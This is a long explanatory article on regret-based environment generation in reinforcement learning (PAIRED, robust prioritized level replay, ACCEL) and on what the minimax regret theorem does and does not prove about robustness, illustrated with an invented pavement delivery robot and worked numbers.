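# Claiming robustness from regret-based environment generation: what adversarial training establishes about real-world corner cases

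## How regret-based environment generation works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes actions and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Much of this training takes place in simulation, because real trials are slow and a half-trained robot can hurt somebody. However, Jiang (2023) observes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that agents easily overfit to the simulated environments they train in and stop learning once they have mastered them.

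Unsupervised environment design (UED) tackles that weakness through the choice of practice environments. An automatic procedure, the generator, proposes or selects environments during training to suit the agent's current policy, rather than engineers fixing them in advance. Many UED methods choose environments by regret, the gap between what the agent achieves in an environment and what it could have achieved there. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the idea in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020).

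### A delivery robot and its level space

Small wheeled robots can carry groceries along pavements, but in 2025 people still steered most machines of this kind, either on board or remotely. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* that remote driving needs constant human attention, which limits how many robots a company can run at once. A robot that steers itself would remove that limit, but it needs streets to train on.

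Wu and colleagues' simulator, URBAN-SIM, assembles such streets in four stages. It joins blocks (straights, curves, roundabouts, T-junctions), divides the ground into pavements, crossings, plazas and planting, lays flat, stepped, sloping or rough surfaces, and places objects from a library of more than 15,000 models. Simulated pedestrians and cyclists move through the finished scene and react to the robot. *SidewalkBench* (2026), a benchmark for pavement navigation, builds its artificial streets from seven types of block in much the same way and adds scans of real streets.

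A free parameter is anything such a simulator leaves open: the width of the pavement, the height of a step, the angle of a ramp, the position of each bin, the route of each pedestrian. Suppose the robot's developers also add rain and time of day. Setting every free parameter produces one fully specified environment, called a level, such as one street layout with its weather and pedestrians. The term doesn't refer to difficulty here. The level space is the set of all levels that the free parameters can produce. Dennis and colleagues write the parameters as θ and allow them to change at every time step, so a level can also be a series of disturbances. In one of their experiments, θ is the extra torque on the joints of a simulated hopping robot.

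The agent's return on a level is the total reward it collects in one run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. When chance affects the result, the relevant figure is the average return over many runs.

Developers worry most about corner cases, which are rare real situations, often unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, in which failure is costly. For example, scaffolding has narrowed the pavement to a metre, it is raining at dusk, and a wheelchair user is coming the other way. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, and Dennis and colleagues gave this as their reason for developing UED. They considered a warehouse robot that picks objects out of a bin. Its developer may not know how the objects typically lie or stack, but can easily state that their positions vary. Listing every relevant edge case, they wrote, "could be impractical or impossible". So the developer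 specifies which parameters can vary, and an automatic search finds the settings worth training on. The search may find the troublesome cases before the robot is deployed.

The search covers only the level space. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warned in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that nobody should expect robust policies from these methods if the free parameters do not match the setting where the agent will work.

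### Three ways of choosing a level

Suppose that a delivery earns the robot 100 points, less one point for every ten seconds on the way, and that a failed delivery earns nothing. Halfway through training the robot drives well on open pavement but gets past roadworks only one time in ten. Four levels might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Level | Robot's average return | Best achievable return | Regret |
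|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pavement | 85 | 90 | 90 − 85 = 5 |
| Roadworks with a short detour | 8 | 80 | 80 − 8 = 72 |
| Roadworks with a long detour | 5 | 50 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Barrier across every route | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Regret on a level is the best return achievable there minus the return the agent achieves. For a policy π and a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that one level.

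**Uniform sampling.** Domain randomization, the usual baseline, does not use the table. It draws levels from a fixed random distribution, typically a uniform one, so each of the four streets gets a quarter of the practice. The robot therefore spends half its time on a street it has nearly mastered and a street that no robot could cross. The method is simple, and engineers use it to train robots for pavements. Milo, the robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), learned to navigate in randomly generated scenes of paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians.

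In a level space of realistic size, the waste is much more than half. Each maze level in Dennis and colleagues' work arranges walls on 169 tiles, and fifty walls can be placed on those tiles in more than 10⁴³ ways. Nearly all of these arrangements are loosely scattered walls. In a blog post, *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show an agent that trained on such arrangements and then cannot find the goal in a plain four-room layout because it has not learned to walk around walls. Random sampling could have produced the four-room layout, but was very unlikely to.

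In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example, a maze with a key and a locked door. In most randomly generated mazes, the agent can ignore the door. In a very small share, the door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch the key first. These are potentially the hardest mazes to learn, but random generation gives the agent almost no practice on them.

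Averaging would cause a separate problem even if every level came up often enough. Dennis and colleagues construct a case with five levels and six policies. One policy earns 75 on every level, which counts as success. Each of the other five earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, for an average of 80. Training for the best average therefore produces a policy that fails on one level instead of the policy that succeeds on all five.

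**Minimizing the agent's return.** In minimax training, the adversary instead picks the level that gives the agent the lowest return. In the table, that level is the barrier, where the robot earns 0 whatever it does and so learns nothing about driving. Jaques and Dennis show a maze that such an adversary built with no path to the goal.

Judging whole policies by their lowest return causes a similar problem. For example, one robot might stay in the depot and earn 0 on every level, while another earns 100 points wherever delivery is possible and loses 1 point when it sets out into a blocked street. The idle robot ranks higher because its lowest return is 0 and the working robot's is −1. Ranking them by largest regret reverses the order, since the idle robot's is 100 and the working robot's is 1. The depot is an invented setting, but the payoffs come from Dennis and colleagues.

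**Maximizing regret.** The barrier has a regret of zero because no policy could have done better there. The clear pavement has a regret of 5 because the robot has little left to gain. The short detour has the highest regret, 72, so the robot practises on it. If its return there rises to 78, the regret drops to 2, and the long detour, at 45, becomes the next choice. The robot thus moves from easier to harder streets without anyone having graded them.

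This ordering depends on the deduction for time. Without it, the best return on both detours would be 100, and a robot that succeeds one time in ten would have a regret of 90 on each. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues have a comparable deduction. Reaching the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. With a limit of 250 steps, a 50-step solution earns 0.82 and a 200-step solution earns 0.28, so an agent that fails on both mazes has more regret on the short one. This is why researchers in this area often claim that regret picks out the easiest level the agent cannot yet solve, a claim that holds where the reward favours speed.

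All three rules come from earlier work in decision theory. Dennis and colleagues link domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the lowest-return adversary to Wald's maximin rule, and their own method to Savage's minimax regret. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over the level space is as small as possible, and they show that training produces such a policy if it reaches a certain equilibrium.

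In a real simulator, the best possible return on each level is unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Every practical algorithm therefore uses a computable estimate of regret. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) lists scoring, replay, sampling, search and evolution among the forms the generator can take. It stresses that the agent and generator are coupled in all of them, because the levels determine what experience the agent gets and the agent's results determine which levels come next.

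Researchers usually describe UED as developing from PAIRED through prioritized level replay to ACCEL. *SPADE* (2026), which belongs to a newer line of work on synthetic executable environments, still describes it this way.

### PAIRED: a learned adversary

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the algorithm from the 2020 paper, trains three policies at once. The protagonist is the one the developer means to deploy, here the delivery robot. The antagonist is a second robot used only for comparison. The adversary builds the levels.

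1. The adversary builds a level through a sequence of choices. In the maze version it receives a view of the half-built grid, the step number and a random vector. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to fifty walls, one per step. For the robot it might set the width of the pavement, then the roadworks, then the pedestrians.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
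3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. This difference is the regret estimate.
4. The adversary receives the estimate as its reward, and an update makes it more likely to build levels of that sort. Both robots update too. On paper the antagonist trains to widen the gap and the protagonist to close it. Dennis and colleagues also let both train on the ordinary reward, which worked better for learning complex behaviour.

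On the short detour, an antagonist that gets through in the best possible time earns 80 while the protagonist averages 8, so the adversary's reward is 72. On the barrier, both robots and the adversary earn nothing. The regret estimate depends heavily on the antagonist's skill. If neither robot can yet get round the roadworks, the gap there is also zero, and the estimate is the same for a hard street as for an impossible one.

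PAIRED can in principle generate any level that the adversary's choices can specify, including intricate ones that random sampling would almost never produce, but the adversary has to learn to find them from sparse reward. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, note that the maze adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and that this reward depends on two agents that keep changing. They found that the adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing simulator, it drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist fell behind and never recovered, and after five million steps it could not drive a plain round track. Mediratta and colleagues largely fixed these problems by rewarding variety in the policies' choices and having the protagonist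 imitate the antagonist.

How the adversary builds levels also affects which ones it finds. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that moved through the grid tile by tile and could put a wall on every one. It could in principle build more levels than the fifty-wall version, but the longest routes its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15. They attribute this to the untrained tile-by-tile adversary building mostly impossible mazes, so that both agents fail, the gap stays at zero and the adversary has nothing to learn from. A delivery-robot team that gave its adversary complete freedom over street furniture could have the same problem.

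Mead and colleagues address the late reward by having the adversary build only the part of the level that is coming into the agent's view. In the street example, the street would take shape ahead of the robot as it drives. The adversary can then receive credit for each piece, and it doesn't design corners that the agent never sees.

### Robust prioritized level replay: random levels and a buffer

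Prioritized level replay has no learned adversary. It draws levels at random, gives each a score and returns to the high scorers. The original version trained the agent on the fresh random levels as well as on the replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues changed this in 2021, and their robust version works like this:

1. A weighted coin decides between exploring and replaying.
2. To explore, the algorithm draws a random level, runs the agent on it and computes a regret estimate from the run. It does not update the policy. If the score is high enough, the level enters a buffer of fixed size and pushes out a lower-scoring one.
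3. To replay, the algorithm takes a level from the buffer, with a preference for high scores and for levels it has not visited recently, whose scores may be out of date. It runs the agent, updates the policy and computes the score again.

If the delivery robot's buffer has room for two streets and the regret estimates are accurate, the two detours stay, with scores of 72 and 45, and the clear pavement and the barrier drop out. Once the robot has learned the short detour, that street's score falls to 2, and almost any new street the robot can still learn from will replace it. Real buffers are larger. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used a buffer of 4,000 mazes and a fair coin.

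Jiang and colleagues discard the training data from random levels, a step they call counterintuitive. They argue that training on random levels tends to favour performance on typical, unstructured cases at the expense of the policy's worst ones. Training only on levels chosen for high regret avoids this tendency, as the theoretical guarantee requires.

The buffer adapts faster than a learned adversary because a single new score can change which levels the agent sees next, while an adversary changes only through many small updates. But the buffer can hold only levels that have been randomly drawn, and Jiang and colleagues state that the method depends completely on the quality of the proposed levels. If a type of street turns up once in ten million draws, a training run that draws a million streets will most likely never include it, however high its regret would have been. This problem grows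 with the level space. Mead and colleagues report that replay methods are sufficient in small environments but fail in larger ones.

With a fair coin, about half of the robot's simulated runs only score streets, and the robot does not learn from them. But the method trains a single agent and needs no adversary.

### ACCEL: small edits to high scorers

ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, keeps the buffer and adds a second source of levels. It comes from Parker-Holder and colleagues, who wanted the search to build on structures it had already found. Their method explores and replays as robust prioritized level replay does, and after each replay it takes three further steps:

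1. It copies the level the agent has just trained on and makes a few random edits.
2. It runs the agent on the edited copy and computes a regret estimate, again without updating the policy.
3. It puts the copy in the buffer if the score is high enough.

In the maze version, an edit adds or removes a wall or moves the goal, and each copy gets five edits. In a simulator for a two-legged walker, an edit picks one of eight terrain settings and raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. The process can start from an empty room. For the delivery robot, it might begin with a bare pavement, then add a bin, a second bin opposite the first, and a pedestrian in the gap. Each addition is kept only if the robot has room to improve on the new street.

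Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one family of mazes over many generations and tested four saved versions of the same agent on it. All four could solve the maze at generation 27. By generation 63 only the two later versions still achieved a high return.

This method can reach levels that random sampling would practically never produce, provided that a chain of small edits leads to them and every level in the chain scores well enough to stay in the buffer. Parker-Holder and colleagues state the underlying assumption that regret varies smoothly, so a level's near neighbours have similar regret. The key-and-door maze fits this assumption poorly, because moving the door one tile onto the route turns an easy maze into a different task. An edit may still produce the hard version, but the scores of neighbouring levels give little indication that it is nearby.

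Some corner cases probably arise only when several conditions coincide. Suppose the robot copes with scaffolding, rain at dusk, an oncoming wheelchair user, or any two of these together, but fails when all three coincide. Streets with only one or two of these conditions then have low regret and tend to drop out of the buffer, so ACCEL would have to reach the full combination through a lucky set of edits or a lucky random draw. ACCEL is much better suited to corner cases that get gradually harder, such as a gap that narrows by a few centimetres at a time.

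Editing also tends to fill the buffer with levels descended from the same few ancestors. In a small grid world with lava tiles, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random levels with a buffer of 10,000 and new random levels a tenth of the time. In the smaller buffer, a larger share of the top levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the agent trained on it did worse. The researchers doubt that tuning such settings will be enough in more open-ended level spaces.

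ACCEL's extra evaluations require little additional simulation. For the same number of policy updates, ACCEL used 369 million steps in the mazes, compared with 327 million for robust prioritized level replay, and 2.07 billion steps for the walker, compared with 1.96 billion.

### Hours of computing

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) presented a faster rewrite of the standard code in *minimax* and timed all the methods on the same maze benchmark. Each run had 30,000 policy updates.

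| Method | Hours, earlier code | Hours, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 63 | 3 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 119 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 |

In the earlier code, PAIRED took almost seven times as long as domain randomization, and the two buffer methods took less than twice as long. The rewritten code moves the mazes onto the graphics processor and runs the agents in parallel, which removes most of the difference.

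A pavement simulator runs more slowly than a grid of tiles. With depth cameras, URBAN-SIM produces 1,800 to 2,600 frames per second on one graphics processor. At one step per frame, the 369 million steps that ACCEL needed for its mazes would take 39 to 57 hours of simulation alone, and there is no evidence that streets can be learned in as few steps as mazes.

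## What the minimax regret theorem proves, and which robustness claims it fits

Suppose the delivery robot has finished training on generated streets and its developers want to call it robust. They first need to write down what they mean, because the word can stand for at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Claim A: the robot beats a baseline on named tests. For example, it completes more deliveries on twenty hand-built streets than a robot trained with domain randomization.
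- Claim B: its regret stays below a stated bound on every level in the level space. For example, on every street the simulator can produce, it earns within 10 points of the best achievable return.
- Claim C: its failure rate is below a stated number under a stated deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs where the robot will work. For example, it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 deliveries in a particular town.
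- Claim D: it never fails catastrophically in any foreseeable case. For example, it never knocks anyone over, whatever the weather, the street or the crowd.

Test results are enough to support claim A. The minimax regret theorem concerns claim B. Developers who cite the theorem for claim C or D are relying on something nobody has proved.

### Why an equilibrium bounds regret

The theorem treats training as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a policy π, and the adversary picks a distribution Λ over levels. The agent tries to minimize R(π, Λ), the average regret of π over levels drawn from Λ, and the adversary tries to maximize it. An agent that maximizes its return is playing the same game, because regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, and the agent's policy does not affect the best achievable return.

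A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices (π°, Λ°) from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The result then takes three steps:

1. Let v = R(π°, Λ°). If π° had a regret above v on some level, the adversary could gain by choosing that level every time. At equilibrium it cannot gain, so π° has a regret of at most v on every level.
2. Take any other policy π′. The agent cannot gain by switching to it, so R(π′, Λ°) ≥ v.
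3. An average of at least v requires at least one level with a regret of at least v. The largest regret of π′ is therefore v or more.

No policy has a lower maximum regret than π°, so π° is a minimax regret policy, and v is the bound in claim B. An equilibrium always exists if both players have finitely many options and can randomize among them. The proof does not show that training finds an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent learning may not converge.

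PAIRED has a third player, the antagonist. To get the same result, Dennis and colleagues assume that the antagonist and the adversary act as one player and make the best possible response to the protagonist. Without this assumption, they prove only that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This is a much weaker guarantee, because it holds even if the protagonist and antagonist are robots that both get stuck at every set of roadworks.

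Real training will stop short of an exact equilibrium, and the bound loosens gradually as it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent's average regret is within ε of the lowest possible on the adversary's levels, and those levels are within δ of the worst possible for that agent, then the agent's largest regret is at most ε + δ above the minimum any agent could achieve. For example, if a robot could still gain up to 3 points on the streets it is practising, and the adversary could still find streets where its regret is up to 4 points higher, the robot is within 7 points of minimax regret.

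Jiang and colleagues extended the equilibrium result to methods that replay levels from a buffer, and they calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the agent also trains on random levels. Suppose a fraction p of the training levels come from an adversary that maximizes regret, the rest are random, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the minimum by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). For returns between 0 and 100, this bound is 10 points when p = 0.95. When p = 0.5, it is 100 points, which is the whole range, so it no longer excludes anything. They also show that, for every p, there are environments where the excess is within a constant factor of this bound.

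### When low regret means success

A regret bound is in points, and developers usually care whether the robot succeeds. Dennis and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects the two. It assumes that every possible return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, with all successes above all failures. Call the gap between the two ranges C = S_min − F_max. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

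- The gap is wider than either range: S_max − S_min < C and F_max − F_min < C.
- Some policy π* succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Every minimax regret policy then also succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof compares such a policy with π*:

1. On a solvable level, π* earns at least S_min and no policy earns more than S_max. The regret of π* is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C.
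2. On an unsolvable level, every policy earns between F_min and F_max. The regret of π* is at most F_max − F_min, again less than C.
3. The largest regret of π* is therefore below C, and the largest regret of a minimax regret policy is no higher.
4. A policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most F_max there, while success would have earned at least S_min. Its regret on that level is at least C, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

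Suppose the delivery robot loses a point every ten seconds and earns 90 on its fastest deliveries, and the developers count any delivery that takes over 500 seconds as failed. Successes then earn between 50 and 90, and failures earn 0. The theorem applies because the gap between failure and the lowest success is 50, which is wider than the spread of 40 among successes. If the developers extend the limit to 600 seconds, successes start at 40. The gap shrinks to 40 and the spread grows to 50, so the theorem no longer applies. A robot that always fails on a street where the best return is 40 has a regret of only 40 there, while a robot that succeeds everywhere but slowly can have a regret of 50.

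The mazes Dennis and colleagues used to test PAIRED do not meet the condition either. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread is about 0.9.

The limit on the failure range matters more for safety. With a gap of 50 points, the worst failure must score less than 50 points below the mildest one. Developers who deduct 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and nothing for giving up break this condition. If they keep the penalty small enough to meet it, the theorem guarantees success on solvable streets, but where success is impossible, it does not guarantee that the robot will stop rather than hit somebody.

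Randomness also creates a problem, because the equilibrium result generally needs policies that randomize, while Theorem 1 sorts each policy into success or failure by its return. In Dennis and colleagues' five-level example, the steady policy earns 75 on every level, so its largest regret is 25. Each risky policy earns 100 except on the one level where it fails, so its largest regret is 100, and minimax regret picks the steady policy. But if the agent can choose one of the risky policies at random before each run, it averages 80 on every level, for a regret of only 20. This mixture becomes the minimax regret policy, even though it fails one run in five on every level. Theorem 1 still formally holds, because an average of 80 lies inside the success range of 75 to 100.

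Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the original analysis gives the agent a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas in practice PAIRED trains a neural network that chooses its actions at random with learned probabilities.

The same proof does limit how often a randomizing policy can fail. If the policy's own choices are the only source of randomness, a minimax regret policy fails on a solvable level with probability at most w/C, where w is the wider of the two spreads. For the robot with the 500-second limit, this bound is 40/50, or 80 percent, which is nearly useless. If the developers deduct one point per hundred seconds instead of per ten, successes score between 95 and 99 and the bound drops to 4/95, about 4 percent. But the time deduction also leads the robot to practise easier streets first, so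 reducing it has a drawback in training.

### The conditions, and the missing real world

Claim B depends on four conditions:

1. The adversary maximizes exact regret. Practical algorithms use estimates, which can be badly wrong.
2. The agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium, or come measurably close to one.
3. The level space is fixed, and the adversary can choose any level in it. If the developers add cyclists to the simulator after training, the old bound does not cover the new streets.
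4. The reward is correct. If passing within a few centimetres of a pedestrian costs nothing, a robot that does so can have zero regret.

Developers also need the reward gap and a single policy that can succeed on every solvable level before they can infer success from low regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret to try to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. They explicitly assume that the reward is reliable on the rare levels that matter most, but concede that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

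The proof concerns only a set of levels, a set of policies and a reward, and it would hold even if no real street resembled any of those levels. The regret bound covers a real case, such as scaffolding in the rain at dusk, only if the set contains a matching level and the robot behaves the same way there as on the real street. Developers have to establish both conditions separately from the proof.

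Regret can also be zero where the harm is greatest. Suppose a steep ramp is so icy that any robot with these wheels that starts on it slides into the road. Every policy then has zero regret, as with the barrier across every route. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, treats this as an advantage of regret, because a regret-maximizing adversary ignores scenarios where nothing can be learned. That is sensible for training, but a real robot on that ramp may still hit a cyclist, and the robot's largest regret does not reflect that danger. Regret compares the robot only with other policies for the same robot, so it does not account for harm that could be avoided by fitting better tyres or keeping the robot indoors when the pavements freeze.

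### From a regret bound to a failure rate

Claim B partly supports claim C. If the robot's regret is at most 5 on every level, its average regret is also at most 5 under any deployment distribution over those levels, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. For agents that can observe which level they are in, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of the best return under every possible distribution if and only if it is within ε of minimax regret. This is a good argument for the method when developers cannot say how often each situation will occur.

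Claim C is about failures, though, and only a very small regret bound guarantees a low failure rate. On a street where the best return is 50, a robot that fails one time in ten and otherwise drives perfectly averages 45, so its regret is 5 and it satisfies a bound of 5. To guarantee fewer than one failure in 10,000 on that street, the bound would have to be below 0.005 points, and a delay of a twentieth of a second adds that much regret. Developers are unlikely to train that close to an equilibrium or measure regret that precisely, so to make claim C they have to measure failures directly.

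Claim D is even further from what the theorem proves. It covers both foreseeable situations outside the level space and streets where every policy fails. It also allows no exceptions, while the regret bound allows some failures almost everywhere.

### A bound that leaves most levels unprotected

Even if all four conditions for claim B hold, the bound may be too loose to be informative. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows this with two T-shaped mazes. The agent walks to a junction and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent cannot see it. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1.

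Suppose two mazes look the same to an agent but need different turns. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. This regret is called irreducible because no single policy can remove it when levels that need different actions look the same.

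Suppose the level space also contains thousands of ordinary mazes in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that stands still. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and stands still in every other maze therefore has a largest regret of 1.0, and it is a minimax regret policy. It satisfies claim B exactly but solves none of the ordinary mazes.

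The adversary makes this worse because, at equilibrium, it offers each T-maze half the time and never offers ordinary mazes, where regret can never be as high. The agent has nothing more to learn in the T-mazes and gets no practice anywhere else. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The delivery robot might face two streets that look identical from the corner, one with the left-hand pavement closed further along and the other with the right-hand pavement closed. The robot earns 90 for the correct choice and runs out of time after the wrong one, so choosing by coin toss gives a regret of 45 on both streets. The best possible bound for the entire level space is then at least 45. A robot that met this bound could fail every time on any street where the best return is 45 or less, and half the time on a street where it is 90. Theorem 1 doesn't apply if the level space contains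 even one such pair, because it assumes that a single policy can succeed on every level.

This affects how researchers should word the guarantee. Mead and colleagues write that, under the reward conditions and at equilibrium, the agent must be able to solve all solvable levels. That is true only if one policy can solve all of them. *SPADE* gives a recent version for language models, estimating regret as the difference between the model's results with and without a hint. It proves that the model at equilibrium is optimal on every environment in a finite class. The proof assumes that a hint always lets the model achieve the best return, and that the model can learn to do equally well without hints. The T-mazes violate the second assumption, because a hint such as "turn left" would help and no amount of training can replace it.

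Beukman and colleagues used robust prioritized level replay with exact regret to test how much stagnation matters in practice. When the random generator produced T-mazes half the time, the buffer filled almost entirely with them, and the agent did poorly on a standard set of ordinary test mazes.

In another test, the agent pulled one of 64 levers. In some levels it could see which lever was correct, and in the rest it had to guess, for stakes ten times as high. Guessing at random gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret can be at most 2 when the answer is visible. The agent trained almost exclusively on the guessing levels and then failed even when it could see the answer.

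The third test used simulated walking robots. Some levels disturbed the robot's joints, and others added or deducted 10,000 points for an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. After training, the four-legged robot averaged a return of −50 on undisturbed walking, compared with 257 under the improved method described below.

They designed these tests to produce irreducible regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate for the adversary to keep choosing the levels with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. Pavement robots seem likely to face this problem, since parked vans and corners hide much of their surroundings.

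### Refining the bound

Many policies can share the same largest regret, and the minimax criterion is indifferent between them. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which continues after the first equilibrium:

1. Find a minimax regret policy, and note which levels the adversary uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation it can meet on those levels. A situation here means everything the agent has seen and done so far in the run.
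3. Remove those levels, and play the game again on the remaining ones. The agent can change its behaviour only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the maze example, the first round makes the coin toss at the junction permanent. The second round excludes the T-mazes, so the adversary chooses ordinary mazes, which look different, and the agent learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the original bound over the whole level space, leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged, and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels.

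Minimizing the worst regret again after every new observation would be simpler, but it can destroy the original guarantee. In one counterexample, the agent bets 100 dollars on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. If it bets with the signal, its largest regret is 2 dollars. An agent that minimizes the worst regret again after seeing the signal ignores the odds and tosses a coin, which raises its largest regret to 100 dollars.

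The refinement needs an equilibrium in every round, and there can be as many rounds as levels, whereas ordinary minimax regret needs only one equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues used four rounds in their maze experiments. The refinement also keeps earlier behaviour fixed, so if a street starts with the same view as one from an earlier round, the robot must make the same first move there, even if another would be better. The final policy is therefore the best among those that keep the earlier behaviour, and a different policy might do better on the remaining streets.

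ReMiDi also has to determine whether a situation could have come from an earlier level. In the paper's experiments, this could be calculated exactly because the environments were deterministic. The paper suggests a learned model for other cases. The test is harder to define for camera images because two streets almost never produce identical pixels. A strict comparison would treat nearly all pairs of streets as distinguishable, including pairs that the robot's network cannot tell apart.

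### What the 2025 convergence proof adds

All of these guarantees depend on reaching an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one because its agent and adversary are both neural networks, so neither side's problem has the single-peaked shape that standard convergence proofs rely on. They therefore changed the game so that they could prove that training converges to some point.

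Their adversary does not build levels. It starts with a fixed list of N levels and adjusts the probability yᵢ of each one. The agent has network parameters x, and sᵢ(x) is its regret on level i. Training looks for

min over x, max over y of: Σ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + α H(y),

where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, and α sets its weight. For a fixed agent, the entropy term gives the adversary's problem exactly one peak. The adversary also learns much faster than the agent, which lets it stay close to that peak as the agent changes.

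Monette and colleagues prove that training then finds an ε-stationary policy, one where the slope of the worst-case objective with respect to the network's parameters is less than ε. For small ε, their bound on the number of training steps grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε makes the bound about sixteen times larger. They note that earlier methods had guarantees only if those methods were assumed to converge.

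Finding a stationary policy is a much weaker result than finding a minimax regret policy. No small change to a stationary policy's network would improve its worst case by much, but a very different network might do far better. A robot that has learned to stop in front of all roadworks could be stationary if every slight change makes it bump into the barriers. The proof also applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

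The assumptions are considerable as well:

- The list of levels is finite and never changes, so the result does not extend to streets outside the list.
- Every level keeps at least a small fixed probability.
- The policy is a smooth function of its parameters and always leaves some chance for every action.
- The adversary's score is regret or negative return, which keeps the game zero-sum.

The entropy term also changes the objective, so even a policy that minimized the new objective perfectly could have a largest regret up to α log N above the true minimum. In their maze experiments with regret, Monette and colleagues used N = 4,000 levels and α = 0.032. These values allow an excess of about 0.27, when the best possible return in a maze is just under 1.

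The version recommended for practical use departs from the proof. It usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, and it uses a more elaborate learning algorithm. It can also score levels by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that succeeds with probability p, and is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. With that score the game is no longer zero-sum, so the proof does not apply. The method improved most on earlier ones on the XLand-Minigrid benchmark, but only when it used learnability.

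## Checking whether training came close to the theorem's conditions

Claim B, the regret bound on every level, requires an adversary that maximizes exact regret and a training run that ends near an equilibrium. Developers cannot confirm either condition from an ordinary training log, because it contains only estimates of regret. An estimate can stay at zero while the robot drives badly, so developers have to test the estimate before they rely on it.

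### How algorithms estimate regret

Dennis and colleagues define regret in PAIRED with an antagonist that has trained to optimality on the level in question. In the algorithm itself, the antagonist only learns alongside the protagonist, and the estimate for a level θ is

gap(θ) = best return among the antagonist's runs − average return over the protagonist's runs.

The gap underestimates the true regret whenever the antagonist scores below the best achievable return. Suppose a score of 1.0 is possible on a street and both robots score 0.6. The estimated regret is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the true regret is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The adversary gets no reward for this street and moves on to others, so neither robot gets the practice it needs on this one.

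Both robots are likely to share such weaknesses because they train on the same streets. Mead and colleagues saw this in their key-and-door mazes, where the antagonist had no more experience with keys than the protagonist. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in control tasks where the agent has to avoid unsafe states.

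The gap can also be too large if chance affects what happens in the level. Suppose a pedestrian blocks the pavement in four runs out of five. The antagonist is scored on its best run, when the pavement is clear, and the protagonist on its average over all five, so two identical robots would show a positive gap.

One alternative is to train a new agent on each level whose regret matters. In their tests of one such method, FARR, So and colleagues gave each new agent 50,000 training steps. They point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that the new agent may fail if the level requires skills that agents normally learn on easier levels.

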